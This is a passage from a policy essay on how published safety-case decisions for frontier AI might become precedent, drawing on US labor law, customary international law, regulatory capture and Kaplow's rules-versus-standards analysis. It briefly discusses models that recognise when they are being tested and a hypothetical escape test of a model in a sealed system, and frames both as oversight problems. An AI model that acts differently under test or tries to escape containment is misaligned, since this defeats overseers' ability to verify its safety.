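| 27 February 2026 | The Board formally restores the text of the 2020 rule | Narrow |

A federal appeal court sent the Browning-Ferris case back to the Board twice, so the workers' legal status remained in dispute for more than ten years. According to the Board's summary of its final decision (NLRB, 2026), the court's instructions required it to clarify the 2015 test, and the decision does not affect cases that arose after the 2020 rule took effect. The Board applied the broad 2015 test to Browning-Ferris in the same week that it reprinted the narrow 2020 test for everyone else.

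The standard remained politically contested after the Board wrote it into a rule. The Board issued the narrow rule during President Trump's first term and tried to replace it under President Biden. In NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026), David Prouty, the Board's only Democratic member, agreed to restore the 2020 text because the court had left no choice, but said he thought it was the wrong standard. The dispute may not be over. According to Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal in *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule*, a union is challenging the 2020 rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bills in Congress could also take the question away from the Board.

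Still, the narrow rule has governed new cases since 2020, whereas the Board changed the test three times between 2015 and 2018 by deciding cases. Replacing a written rule requires a public proposal and a comment period, which gives opponents time to prepare a lawsuit. But the narrow rule has lasted mostly because of the Texas court, and a different judge might have let the 2023 rule stand.

The economic theories help explain why the Board's law doesn't settle. Unions and employers' groups are both repeat players, so Rubin's main condition is roughly met. But the members' biases don't average out as judges' biases do in Ponzetto and Fernandez's theory, because a new president can appoint several like-minded members in succession. The Board can also overrule a precedent outright instead of moving part of the way. By long-standing custom this takes three votes (Brightmine, *Additional NLRB Member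 Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*, 2026), so a party with three members can do it alone. Since each side wins in turn, the pattern isn't capture by one industry. An AI regulator whose leaders all changed with the president could also keep reversing its precedents.

### Counting the reversals

Estimates of how often the Board reverses itself can mislead. In 2016, an employers' coalition and Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers, reported that President Obama's Board had overturned more than 4,000 years of precedent, a figure they got by adding up the ages of the decisions it had reversed. Under this method, a ruling that overturns five 30-year-old decisions on the same point counts as 150 years, while one that overturns a three-year-old decision counts as only three, even if it changes the law just as much. This makes a Board that overturns old precedents look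 far more disruptive than a successor that reverses those changes.

Such counts also omit the precedents the Board keeps. In the week of the Browning-Ferris decision, the Board declined to overrule a 1970 decision that limits what employers must pay for refusing to bargain.

The Board's rule on workers' abusive outbursts during protests has changed direction three times in about six years. In 2020, the Board made it easier for employers to discipline workers for these outbursts. It reversed this in 2023, as Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* recounts. Republicans gained a 3–1 majority in August 2026, and the next month the Board reversed the 2023 decision, its first reversal under the new majority, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. It is hard to believe that the Board learned enough about outbursts in that time to justify three changes.

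Reversals can also undo outcomes that seemed final. In 2017, the Board allowed judges to resolve complaints through consent orders that only the employer had agreed to. It overruled that decision retroactively in 2024, and in one week of February 2026 it revoked orders involving Starbucks, Apple, Walmart and another employer. An AI developer that had built its safeguards around an approved safety case would have reason to fear that a later reversal could undo the approval.

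### When a case decides more than it needs to

In March 2026, a federal appeals court limited the Board's freedom to make policy this way. In its 2023 *Cemex* decision, the Board had announced a new standard for ordering employers that broke the law during a union election campaign to bargain with the union. It later applied that standard to Brown-Forman, whose workers at the Woodford Reserve distillery had voted against a union.

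Two of the three judges refused to enforce the order. They accepted that Brown-Forman had broken the law, but held that *Cemex* set a general rule, which the Board should have issued through rulemaking. They reasoned that the new standard didn't come from the facts of the *Cemex* case, and that the Board hadn't needed it because it had found that the older standard justified the same result. Morgan Lewis' *Sixth Circuit Rejects the NLRB's Cemex Bargaining Order Standard* (2026) sets out this reasoning; the firm had filed a brief for employers' organisations in the case.

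The third judge dissented, relying on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that gives great weight to the Board's choice of method. Shahriari-Parsa's *The Trouble with Policing Adjudicatory Rulemaking* calls the ruling perhaps the century's strongest attempt to limit how agencies make law in individual cases. Its reach is still uncertain. In May, the Board asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Dinsmore's *NLRB Asks Sixth Circuit to Revisit its Rejection of Cemex* (2026). Another appeal court upheld the original *Cemex* order under the older standard without ruling on the new one, as Proskauer's *Cemex Status Quo* reports. The Board's policy is also not to change its approach nationally when a single appeal court disagrees.

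Under the ruling, an agency must respect the distinction between a holding and a passing remark. Suppose an American AI regulator refused to approve Larch 2 because it completed 30 of 60 laboratory tasks, and announced in the same decision that every developer must commission outside tests each year. The refusal might well survive in court, but a court that followed the March ruling would probably not let the regulator enforce the testing requirement against the next developer. To impose it, the regulator would have to issue a written rule or wait for a case whose outcome depended on a missing outside test.

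## How the practice of states becomes law

Customary international law comes from how states behave and what they believe the law requires. A government cannot change it by appointing like-minded members to a board, as a new US president can with labour law, because no board or legislature makes it and few disputes about it reach a court. It can bind a state that never signed a treaty on the subject. If governments began publishing their decisions on AI safety cases, those decisions could come to bind other governments in the same way.

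### The North Sea dispute and the two elements of custom

In the 1960s, West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the North Sea seabed. The Danes and the Dutch wanted each boundary to be equally far from the two countries' coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have left Germany with a small share. A 1958 convention contained this equidistance rule, but Germany hadn't ratified it. Its neighbours argued that the rule had since become custom and bound Germany anyway.

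In the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases (Germany / Denmark; Germany / Netherlands)* (1969), the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that the equidistance method had become customary law through states' use of it. The parties had cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the method. But more than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty that prescribed it, or soon did, so they were presumably just applying the treaty. Nothing showed that the others had chosen the method because they thought the law required it. The court said that states following a custom must "feel that they are conforming to what amounts to a legal obligation".

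Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. In the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treats it as one of two elements of a customary rule. The other is a general practice, and each needs its own evidence. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it, so the practice is only a habit. A belief that no practice supports is "mere aspiration".

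The requirement of belief creates a well-known puzzle, because the first states to follow a new custom would be wrong to believe that the law already demands it. In practice, a government often argues that the new duty follows from an older, more general one, and other governments accept or reject the argument.

### How much practice is enough

The Commission sets no minimum number of states. The practice must be widespread, representative and nearly uniform, and it must include the states that the rule affects most, which are called "specially affected". A custom about foreign investment, for example, would need support from the countries that export capital and from those that receive it. By analogy, a custom about releasing frontier AI models would need the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, as well as countries that only use the models. The Commission warns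 that "specially affected" doesn't mean powerful, but in frontier AI the specially affected states and the powerful ones overlap heavily.

A practice that states follow too inconsistently does not become law. In 1950, Colombia claimed that a country sheltering someone in its embassy could decide by itself whether that person's offence was political. The International Court of Justice found that states' behaviour had been too contradictory and too influenced by political expediency to establish a custom. Occasional lapses matter less. A practice does not need to last for a fixed period to become law, though the Commission says that there is no "instant custom".

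Two of the Commission's points about evidence matter especially for AI. First, other states must know about a practice for it to count, so a regulator's private understanding with a developer does not. Second, a practice is better evidence that a state feels bound when the state follows it to its own disadvantage. A government's decision to block its own country's most valuable company is therefore more convincing evidence than a decision to block a foreign rival.

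### Silence, objection and breach

A state can accept a custom by keeping quiet, but only if the practice called for a reaction and the state knew about it and had enough time and ability to respond. Many governments lack that ability. At a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026, Kiribati's representative said that its delegation had three people, and that the officer who would draft its position on international law "must do everything else" too. Brazil's representative argued that the mere lack of a formal protest can't be read as consent, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Brazil's approach would make custom form more slowly, but it would protect countries with few lawyers.

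A state can avoid being bound by a rule by becoming a persistent objector. It has to object while the rule is still forming, make the objection clear to other states, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had dropped the objection. If many states object, the rule never forms. Case law is very different, because a company can't escape a precedent by having opposed it from the start.

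States also break rules. The International Court of Justice had to decide how violations affect a custom when Nicaragua sued the United States for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court couldn't apply the UN Charter directly because of a condition the United States had attached to accepting its jurisdiction, so it applied custom instead. But states often use force and interfere in one another's affairs, so it is hard to find a settled practice of not doing so.

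In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that for a customary rule to exist, states need only follow it in general, provided that they treat departures as breaches. If a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule, the effect is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence succeeds. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador and its neighbours, and self-defence is an exception to the ban on force. The court held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken the customary duty not to intervene in another state's affairs.

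Under the Nicaragua approach, a breach doesn't loosen the rule as long as the offender offers an excuse, much as a judge who distinguishes a precedent leaves it standing. This limits drift, but it gives less protection against excuses that gradually get broader.

The Court added that practice must confirm what states declare. But it then relied heavily on states' votes on UN resolutions and examined little of what they had done. Critics have faulted the judgment for this ever since.

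### Why companies can't make custom

According to the Commission, the conduct of corporations neither creates nor expresses custom. Even if every frontier developer ran the same safety test for ten years and sincerely felt obliged to, no custom would exist. The convergence among company safety policies therefore does not establish custom by itself.

Companies can still influence custom indirectly, by prompting states to act or by recording what states do. Private conduct matters to the extent that states endorse it or react to it, so a developer's safety case could matter once a government has accepted or rejected it. The government's response would count as state practice whether it came from a court, a legislature or a regulator, and the International Law Commission includes administrative guidance to private companies. Decisions by the EU's AI Office might also count, where member states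 have given the EU the relevant powers.

### When refusals to release a model would become custom

Suppose some governments start requiring an escape test, in which outside experts spend four weeks trying to get a model to break out of a sealed computer system. Everything in the table is invented, including the model.

| Year | What governments do | Effect on custom |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Canada, Japan and Brazil refuse to allow the release of Larch 4 without the test. They publish their reasons, which cite national statutes | Three states have begun a practice, but obeying one's own statute isn't evidence of *opinio juris* |
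| 2029 | Sixty more countries, from every region, refuse similar models | The practice is widespread, but could still be a habit |
| 2030 | Most of them declare that international law forbids a state to allow the release of an untested model that could damage other countries' computers | This is the first good evidence of *opinio juris* |
| 2031 | The United States and China require the test and make the same declaration | The states most affected have joined |
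| 2032 | One country allows an untested release. Others protest that this is illegal, and it pleads an emergency | The protests and the excuse both treat the rule as law |

A court could plausibly find a custom in 2031 and would have a much stronger basis for doing so after 2032. Nobody would announce at the time that the practice had become law, and lawyers would probably argue for years about when it did.

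The declaration of 2030 is the hardest step. Governments could base it on the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. But a government that allows an untested release doesn't know that the model will do harm. Its critics would have to argue that refusing to find out is as bad as knowing, and other states might not agree.

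Several things could stop the custom from forming. The governments could describe the test as good policy that the law doesn't require. They could sign a treaty on testing, and then their testing might show only that they were complying with the treaty. They could also require tests that were too different. In 1951, the International Court of Justice refused to recognise a ten-mile limit on the lines that countries draw across their bays, because some countries had adopted it and others had chosen different limits. If Canada required four weeks of outside testing and Japan accepted an afternoon of testing by the developer, at most a duty to do some kind of test could become custom.

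The United States could do the most to prevent or weaken the custom. If it and several other important states refused to take part, the custom would probably not form. If it alone objected from 2027 onwards, the custom might still form and oblige every other country to require the test, but it would not bind the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

### States' positions on cyber operations

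The closest recent test of this process is government hacking. States have been publishing their views on how international law applies to cyber operations since about 2012, and about 35 had issued their own by 2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), over 100 states have now published positions individually or collectively. The African Union and the EU, which have 82 members between them, each adopted a joint text, so most of these states are included at least partly because of a collective document.

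At the United Nations meeting in July 2026, nearly every speaker agreed that existing international law applies in cyberspace, including the UN Charter's ban on force, though Venezuela denied that there was a universal view. States disagree about what the law requires.

| Subject | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Brazil considers it a rule that a cyber operation can break. Britain considers it a principle that doesn't create a separate prohibition |
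| Intervention in another state's affairs | States agree that coercive operations are unlawful but not, as New Zealand pointed out, on when an operation becomes coercive |
| Harmful activity from a state's territory | Some states accept a legal duty to take reasonable steps against it, and others regard this as voluntary |
| Armed conflict | Most speakers want the laws of war to apply in full. China urged "greater prudence", and Cuba rejected automatic application |

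The dispute about sovereignty is more complicated than the table suggests. Kułaga (2024) identifies three main models in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. The third dispute in the table matters most for AI because it concerns the *Corfu Channel* duty, which a custom on testing might build on. *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* records an explicit rejection of that duty as binding law in cyberspace.

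The positions have not clearly become new rules. Visek (2025) explains in *International Law and Cyberspace* that many of the basic rules states discuss are already customary. Governments are therefore mostly interpreting old custom, and they have confirmed that it covers computers but haven't settled how. Israel's representative told the July meeting that states' views differed widely, so care was needed before claiming that a particular position was already law.

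Governments usually hack in secret, so other states see their legal opinions but little of their practice. Many of the opinions are also provisional. African Union members noted in their *Common African Position* that their views may evolve with technology. The eleven norms of responsible behaviour that states have agreed on are expressly voluntary, so following one is poor evidence of a legal duty.

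Still, governments are much more willing to take positions on controversial legal questions than they were when Mačák described them as extremely reluctant in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules*. Their published positions also show where they disagree. In a 2021 text collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit, Brazil applied the two-element test and found too little state practice and *opinio juris* to support a new customary rule weakening sovereignty online.

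### What governments have published on frontier AI

Governments have made many political statements about frontier AI but far less law. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, affirmed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. They didn't describe this responsibility as a duty of states under international law.

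The UN General Assembly came closer to legal language in March 2024, when it called on states to refrain from using AI systems that can't be operated in compliance with human rights law. The resolution refers to existing law and doesn't mention any particular test before release. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature that September, requires its parties to ensure that risks to human rights and democracy are assessed. As a treaty, it binds only the states that ratify it.

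When they met in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, but neither described it as a legal obligation.

None of these statements describes testing a frontier model before release as a customary duty. National AI laws don't do so either, because they set out what a state requires of companies, not what it thinks it owes other states. A government could easily change this by stating, when it refuses a release, that international law also requires the refusal. If it hesitates, the likely reason is that other governments could quote the statement back to it when its own companies wanted an exemption.

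### Whether custom is too slow and too deferential to power

The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued in 1999 that states follow custom when it happens to suit them or when a stronger state forces them to. The aftermath of the Nicaragua case supports this view. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* (Lahmann, 2022) similarly describes the argument over sovereignty as a contest between a group that includes the United States and its closest intelligence partners and one that includes China, Russia and Iran. Two governments could block almost any custom on frontier AI, and both want their own developers to win.

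Powerful states sometimes fail to get the rule they want. The leading naval powers long wanted territorial waters to extend only three miles from the coast, so that their ships could go almost anywhere. Most other countries came to claim twelve miles, and the United States adopted that limit for itself in 1988. The change took decades and was partly a bargain, because the United States had negotiated rights of passage through straits in the meantime.

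Custom can form much faster. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, it didn't ask permission to fly over other countries, and they didn't protest. By 1963, the General Assembly had declared space free for all states to explore. But the two space powers wanted that freedom, and other states only had to not object. A custom on testing would require the leading AI powers to restrain themselves, which is much harder. Even six years would be too long for custom to be the main safeguard, since a developer that releases a model every two months would release 36 in that time.

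Governments don't always have to wait for a new custom to form, because a court can apply an old one to a new danger. Vanuatu, a Pacific state with about 300,000 people, led the campaign for the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. In July 2025, 28 months after the request, the Court answered that custom already obliges states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The opinion isn't binding, and the Court could draw on decades of environmental law, while AI has no comparable body of law. But the General Assembly could ask a similar question about frontier AI, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request.

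## What the cases share and where they differ

Unlike most of the nine regimes, customary law can form without a court or regulator that decides for everyone. The table rates each regime on the five conditions for precedent and on consistency, drift and capture. The ratings are rough because several regimes contain both a success and a failure.

| Regime | Public | Gives reasons | Deciding body | Comparable | Costly to depart from | Consistency | Drift | Capture |
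|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Good in the pilot, later hard to check | Thresholds changed both ways | The company judges itself |
| EU and state AI rules | Partly | Partly | In the EU | Partly | Not yet | Untested | Possible through reference models | A risk in private dialogue |
| Negligence suits | Unless they settle | Judges do, juries don't | Yes | Yes | After an appeal | Varies by state and jury | Little sign | Companies choose what to settle |
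| FTC privacy settlements | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Seems good | Stricter | Priorities change with the government |
| Medical devices | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uneven | Can loosen | Industry fees and negotiated targets |
| British safety cases | Nuclear more than offshore | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seems good | Stricter in nuclear power | Low, except for the Nimrod |
| Aircraft approval | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Good for air taxis | Looser for the 737 MAX | Serious at Boeing |
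| US labor board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for a majority | Poor over time | Little, as reversals are open | The parties take turns |
| Customary law | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Uneven | Excuses may broaden | Powerful states |

The labor board meets four of the five conditions, yet its law is probably the least stable among the nine regimes. Medical device clearances constrain the next decision very tightly, since a reviewer may have to accept a comparison with a recalled product. However, they give little assurance that the original product was safe. The five conditions make a decision bind later ones, but whether the resulting norm is good depends on other features of the regime. Nine regimes are too few to identify those features with confidence.

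### Consistency

Decisions seem to have been most consistent where one body made them all and had a reason to follow its earlier ones. The FTC and Britain's HSE apparently asked much the same of similar companies. American state courts, by contrast, disagreed for 35 years about when an owner could sue a builder for purely financial losses. But having a single body isn't enough to ensure consistency, since a majority of three on the labor board can overrule a precedent.

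The FTC and HSE may look more successful than they are, because outsiders rarely see the investigations the FTC drops or the offshore safety cases HSE accepts. The state courts look worse partly because anyone can read their decisions and count the contradictions. An AI regulator that published everything would probably look less consistent than one that published little, and critics should allow for that.

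Regulators can also treat unlike cases alike, as British inspectors did when they cited one reactor's lifting limit against a fundamentally different design. Written reasons reduce this problem because an applicant can use them to argue that a precaution serves no purpose in its own case.

### Drift

Whether standards loosened or became stricter mostly depended on who chose the point of comparison. Manufacturers choose the predicates, or earlier devices, against which their new medical devices are compared, and Boeing presented the 737 MAX as a change to a 1967 design. In both cases, the accepted standard could loosen without anyone deciding that it should. The FTC and Britain's nuclear regulator chose what to demand, and their standards became stricter. The EU Code lets developers compare a new model with a reference model, which puts them in the manufacturers' position, so loosening is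 the greater worry there.

Anthropic only partly fits this pattern. It chooses its own comparisons, and it narrowed its weapons threshold shortly before a report that relied on the new wording. But it has also raised its own risk ratings. Its reputation for caution and METR's attention probably encourage it to do so, and a developer with neither might judge itself more leniently.

Drift became visible when someone had to review the whole standard. Offshore operators in Britain, for example, must review their entire safety case at least every five years, and the FAA should check old air taxi criteria against current technology before reusing them. The labor board avoids drift by openly overruling its precedents, but this leaves employers and unions with little to rely on.

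### Capture

Capture was most serious where the organisation under review also controlled the reviewers. Boeing employees approved work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and the British defence ministry accepted the safety case for its own aircraft.

Informed opponents, such as the rivals and pilots who commented on Joby's air taxi, protected well against this danger. Frontier AI has well-informed rivals too, but they rarely see enough of one another's evidence to object to it. Britain also reduced the danger by taking responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that developed the oil fields.

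### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by codifying rules at the start. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. In Kaplow's terms, a rule's content is set before anyone acts. A standard is a broad command, such as "release only safe models", whose content is set when someone applies it to what a person has already done. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more to use because both the people who must obey them and those who judge compliance have to work out what they mean.

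Suppose a rule takes 100 weeks of expert work to write and 1 week to apply to each model, while a standard takes 20 weeks to write and 5 weeks to apply. For *n* models:

*cost of the rule = 100 + n*

*cost of the standard = 20 + 5n*

The rule and the standard take the same total number of weeks at 20 models. If technical progress makes the rule obsolete after 12 models, the rule will have taken 112 weeks and the standard 80.

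So far, each decision under the standard starts from nothing. Now suppose the regulator publishes full reasons whenever a model raises a new question, which takes 3 extra weeks, for a total of 8. Any model that raises no new question can follow an earlier decision in 2 weeks. If one model in three raises a new question, the average is 4 weeks:

*(8 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 4*

| Models | Written rule | Standard without precedent | Standard with precedent |
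|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 80 | 68 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 30 | 130 | 170 | 140 |

With precedent, the standard takes less work than the rule until about the 27th model. The saving depends on how often new models resemble old ones. Over 12 releases, publishing reasons saves work only if fewer than six models raise new questions. If all 12 do, the total is 116 weeks, which is more than writing the rule would take.

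It isn't clear how much developers could reuse at present. Mowshowitz found almost all of the material in Anthropic's August report meaningfully new, which suggests little reuse, although a report can use new facts to support an old argument.

Precedent also makes mistakes take longer to correct. If five later models relied on the first decision and it turns out to be wrong, the regulator has to examine all six again. At 5 weeks each, this adds 30 weeks and raises the total for the 12 releases from 68 weeks to 98. Precedent then takes longer than deciding every case separately, but still less time than the rule.

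These figures leave out accidents, which matter far more than the experts' time. Kaplow's other main argument is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. This favours rules over standards, but a published decision has some of the same advantage, because later developers can read what "safe" means instead of guessing as the first one had to. The obsolete rule is also worse than the figures show, because besides wasting the effort of writing it, it may permit a dangerous model.

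Kaplow separates the timing of a law from its level of detail, and debates about AI often confuse the two. "An outside team must test every model before release" is a rule written in advance, but it is simple and could stay useful for years. A list of 60 laboratory tasks with a pass mark might be obsolete within months. Anthropic's experience with fixed lists of safeguards is therefore better evidence against detailed rules than against rules written in advance.

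### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that frontier AI regulation begin with high-level principles and become more rule-based over time. The law might first require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would then closely monitor compliance. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each deployment, and some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build up their own expertise.

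They would still write a few specific rules immediately, such as rules on which categories of information developers must report. For other subjects, such as preventing misuse, they would set an objective and let developers choose how to meet it. The objective might be a certain level of resistance to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They would keep even voluntary standards fairly abstract at first.

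The proposal depends on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are immature.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
5. Regulators lack expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

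If some of these assumptions are false, Schuett and colleagues think a more rule-heavy approach might be better. Most still look right. METR's work supports the sixth, since METR could explain why a small staff survey was weak evidence without first writing a rule about surveys. But METR had access to material that a regulator working only from public documents would lack. The fourth assumption doesn't clearly favour either approach, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. A company that would abuse a vague principle might also find ways around a detailed rule.

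American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. Regulators began with concrete rules from in-house experts and later modified them with a more principle-based approach. That order makes sense when the regulator already knows which precautions work, and few people could claim to know that about frontier AI.

When a regulator starts with principles, the difficult part is deciding when to replace them with rules. A developer that benefits from a vague principle will say that the science isn't mature enough for a rule, and a regulator without a record of its decisions may find it hard to disagree. But if the regulator has accepted the same safeguard for the same reasons in eight cases, it has most of a draft rule and good evidence that the rule is workable. Precedent could therefore help regulators move from principles to rules, the two stages that Schuett and colleagues propose.

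### What is peculiar to frontier AI

The small number of developers weakens both precedent and rules. A regulator that oversees only a handful of companies will make few decisions, and each company can dismiss a rival's case as peculiar to that rival. Writing a rule is also less worthwhile when it will be used less often. But a competent office could read every safety case in full, which HSE could hardly do for every British workplace.

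Short model generations also damage both precedents and detailed rules, but they damage the rules more. A rule loses its value if its test becomes too easy, while a precedent's reasoning may still hold after its test results have expired. Inability arguments are an exception, since their reasoning expires too. Some of the tests developers use as evidence have already become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second report, the best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, which means models scored too highly for the tests to tell them apart.

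Redacting evidence mainly weakens precedent, because later developers can follow a rule without knowing the facts behind it but need the facts behind a decision to use it as precedent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes some of the material that was available to METR but not to the public: five redacted passages, an internal review of Anthropic's report, results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the list of survey questions.

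Models that recognise when they are being tested weaken rules and precedents about equally. A rule that sets a pass mark and a precedent that accepted a score both depend on the model behaving similarly outside the test. If a newer model is better at telling tests from real use, the same score is weaker evidence. A regulator can at least distinguish the older decision on this ground, as Anthropic did when it excluded two models from the scope of its pilot report. A rigid rule would still apply until it was amended.

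The possibility that the first failure will be too large to learn from counts most against precedent, especially liability precedent. Courts ruled on tugs without radios after barges had sunk. *The Nimrod Review* could work out what had gone wrong because the accident left most of the air force, and the country, intact. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the argument of legal scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski that regulating in advance may prevent harms for which lawsuits could only compensate. But a regulator that decides on a safety case before release also acts before the harm, so the objection is much weaker against precedents from approvals than against precedents from lawsuits. It also applies in part to rules, since legislators often learn what to require from earlier disasters.

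### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't count. They asked experts how AI companies were trying to influence American policy. The most common answers were:

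| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Industry's high status among policymakers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak regulation, or none, than about strict rules that protect incumbents from competition. The study is small and measures experts' beliefs rather than what companies achieved. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agreeing on what would count as capture is also difficult, because the interviewees gave 14 different goals for AI regulation.

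Researchers writing more recently are more alarmed about regulatory capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were trying to influence public debate and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The paper also reports that the EU's Code of Practice became weaker at each stage of drafting, until its human rights protections were optional. If industry influence explains this, the Code that developers now cite as written law already reflects some capture. But the study doesn't try to measure how much capture occurs, and journalists write about disputes more often than about uneventful regulation.

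The evidence that companies submit in public may be less of a worry. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to them.

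Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But companies that cite less evidence may still have as much influence, and they can also lobby in private. Safety cases also differ from public comments because a university can cite more published research than a developer but can't produce test results for a model it has never had access to. Companies' information advantage is therefore likely to be much greater in decisions about particular models than in debates about general rules.

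*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where innovation is fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI has all three features. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that other industries, such as law, education and health care, might capture a central AI regulator to protect themselves from competition. It also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. This gives some reason to doubt that large developers support regulation mainly to exclude small ones, but it doesn't address the weak rules that Wei and colleagues' interviewees were concerned about. A regulator that publishes its reasons would be better protected against both kinds of pressure than one that negotiates privately.

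### Possible remedies

A public register of decisions would be an inexpensive improvement. Similar records let researchers trace the chain of earlier devices behind a metal hip implant. An AI register should include refusals and withdrawn safety cases, and note which later decisions rely on each entry. When Anthropic discovered that it had overlooked its contractor platforms, such a register could have shown which other conclusions needed checking.

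Developers may fear that a register would help people sue them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That seems too optimistic for a developer that discloses a weakness before fixing it, given how quickly California used OpenAI's research against the company. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its own reasons instead of the whole safety case.

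Someone other than the developer should write those reasons, which would do more than any other remedy here to turn safety cases into precedents. METR (2025) planned to regularly assess each company's risk of losing control of its models and to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. METR's 2026 report on four companies took this approach. Outside assessments are valuable even without legal force, but they would guide later decisions better if the assessor finished before a model's release and could refuse approval. The main obstacle is the shortage of independent experts.

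With perhaps a few dozen decisions to read, every developer could reasonably have a duty to cite the relevant ones, including those that hurt its case, and to explain how its own case differs. The regulator should have the same duty. Both would then have to justify departing from a precedent, which AI documents mostly don't do now.

Citing earlier safety cases could become a formality. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Many of those comments may have deserved rejection, but Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to make their rules easier to defend in court. A regulator could likewise cite an old safety case to make its decision easier to defend, without letting the case affect the decision. Developers might also distinguish every unfavourable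 decision, as state courts did with the economic loss rule, so one body needs the power to reject bad distinctions for everyone.

Comparison with a fixed baseline is the most direct remedy for drift toward either laxity or excessive strictness. A regulator could use an acceptable level of risk as the baseline, such as the one-in-ten-million annual chance of disaster in the invented safety case for Larch 2, and let the tests change. The baseline shouldn't be a particular model or test, since both go out of date.

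Drift could then return whenever a developer replaces a hard test with an easy one. To prevent this, the regulator could require the developer to run both tests on the same models at least once. Suppose Larch 3 completes 5 of the 60 old laboratory tasks and 12 of 40 new ones. The old limit of 6 tasks corresponds to roughly 14 new ones (12 ÷ 5 × 6 = 14.4). If the developer proposes a limit of 20, the regulator has a reason to object. One model gives only a crude conversion, so several would be better.

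Expiry dates are more useful for evidence than for reasoning. Test results for Larch 2 become less reliable as users discover new ways to draw out its abilities, but the argument that testers should look for those ways remains sound. The five-year reviews of British oil platforms would be far too infrequent for AI. Larch 2's case lapses after a year or a 10 per cent increase in training, which is closer to what a regulator would need. Renewal should also require new evidence. Otherwise, people may treat the lack of an accident as proof of safety, as they did with the Nimrod.

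Periodic codification would turn settled points from the decisions into written rules, perhaps once a year. The FAA did something similar when it replaced repeated special conditions for small jets with general standards. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes a related process within companies, using safety cases and general safety policies to inform each other. American regulators may have to codify anyway if more courts follow the one that rejected the labor board's *Cemex* standard.

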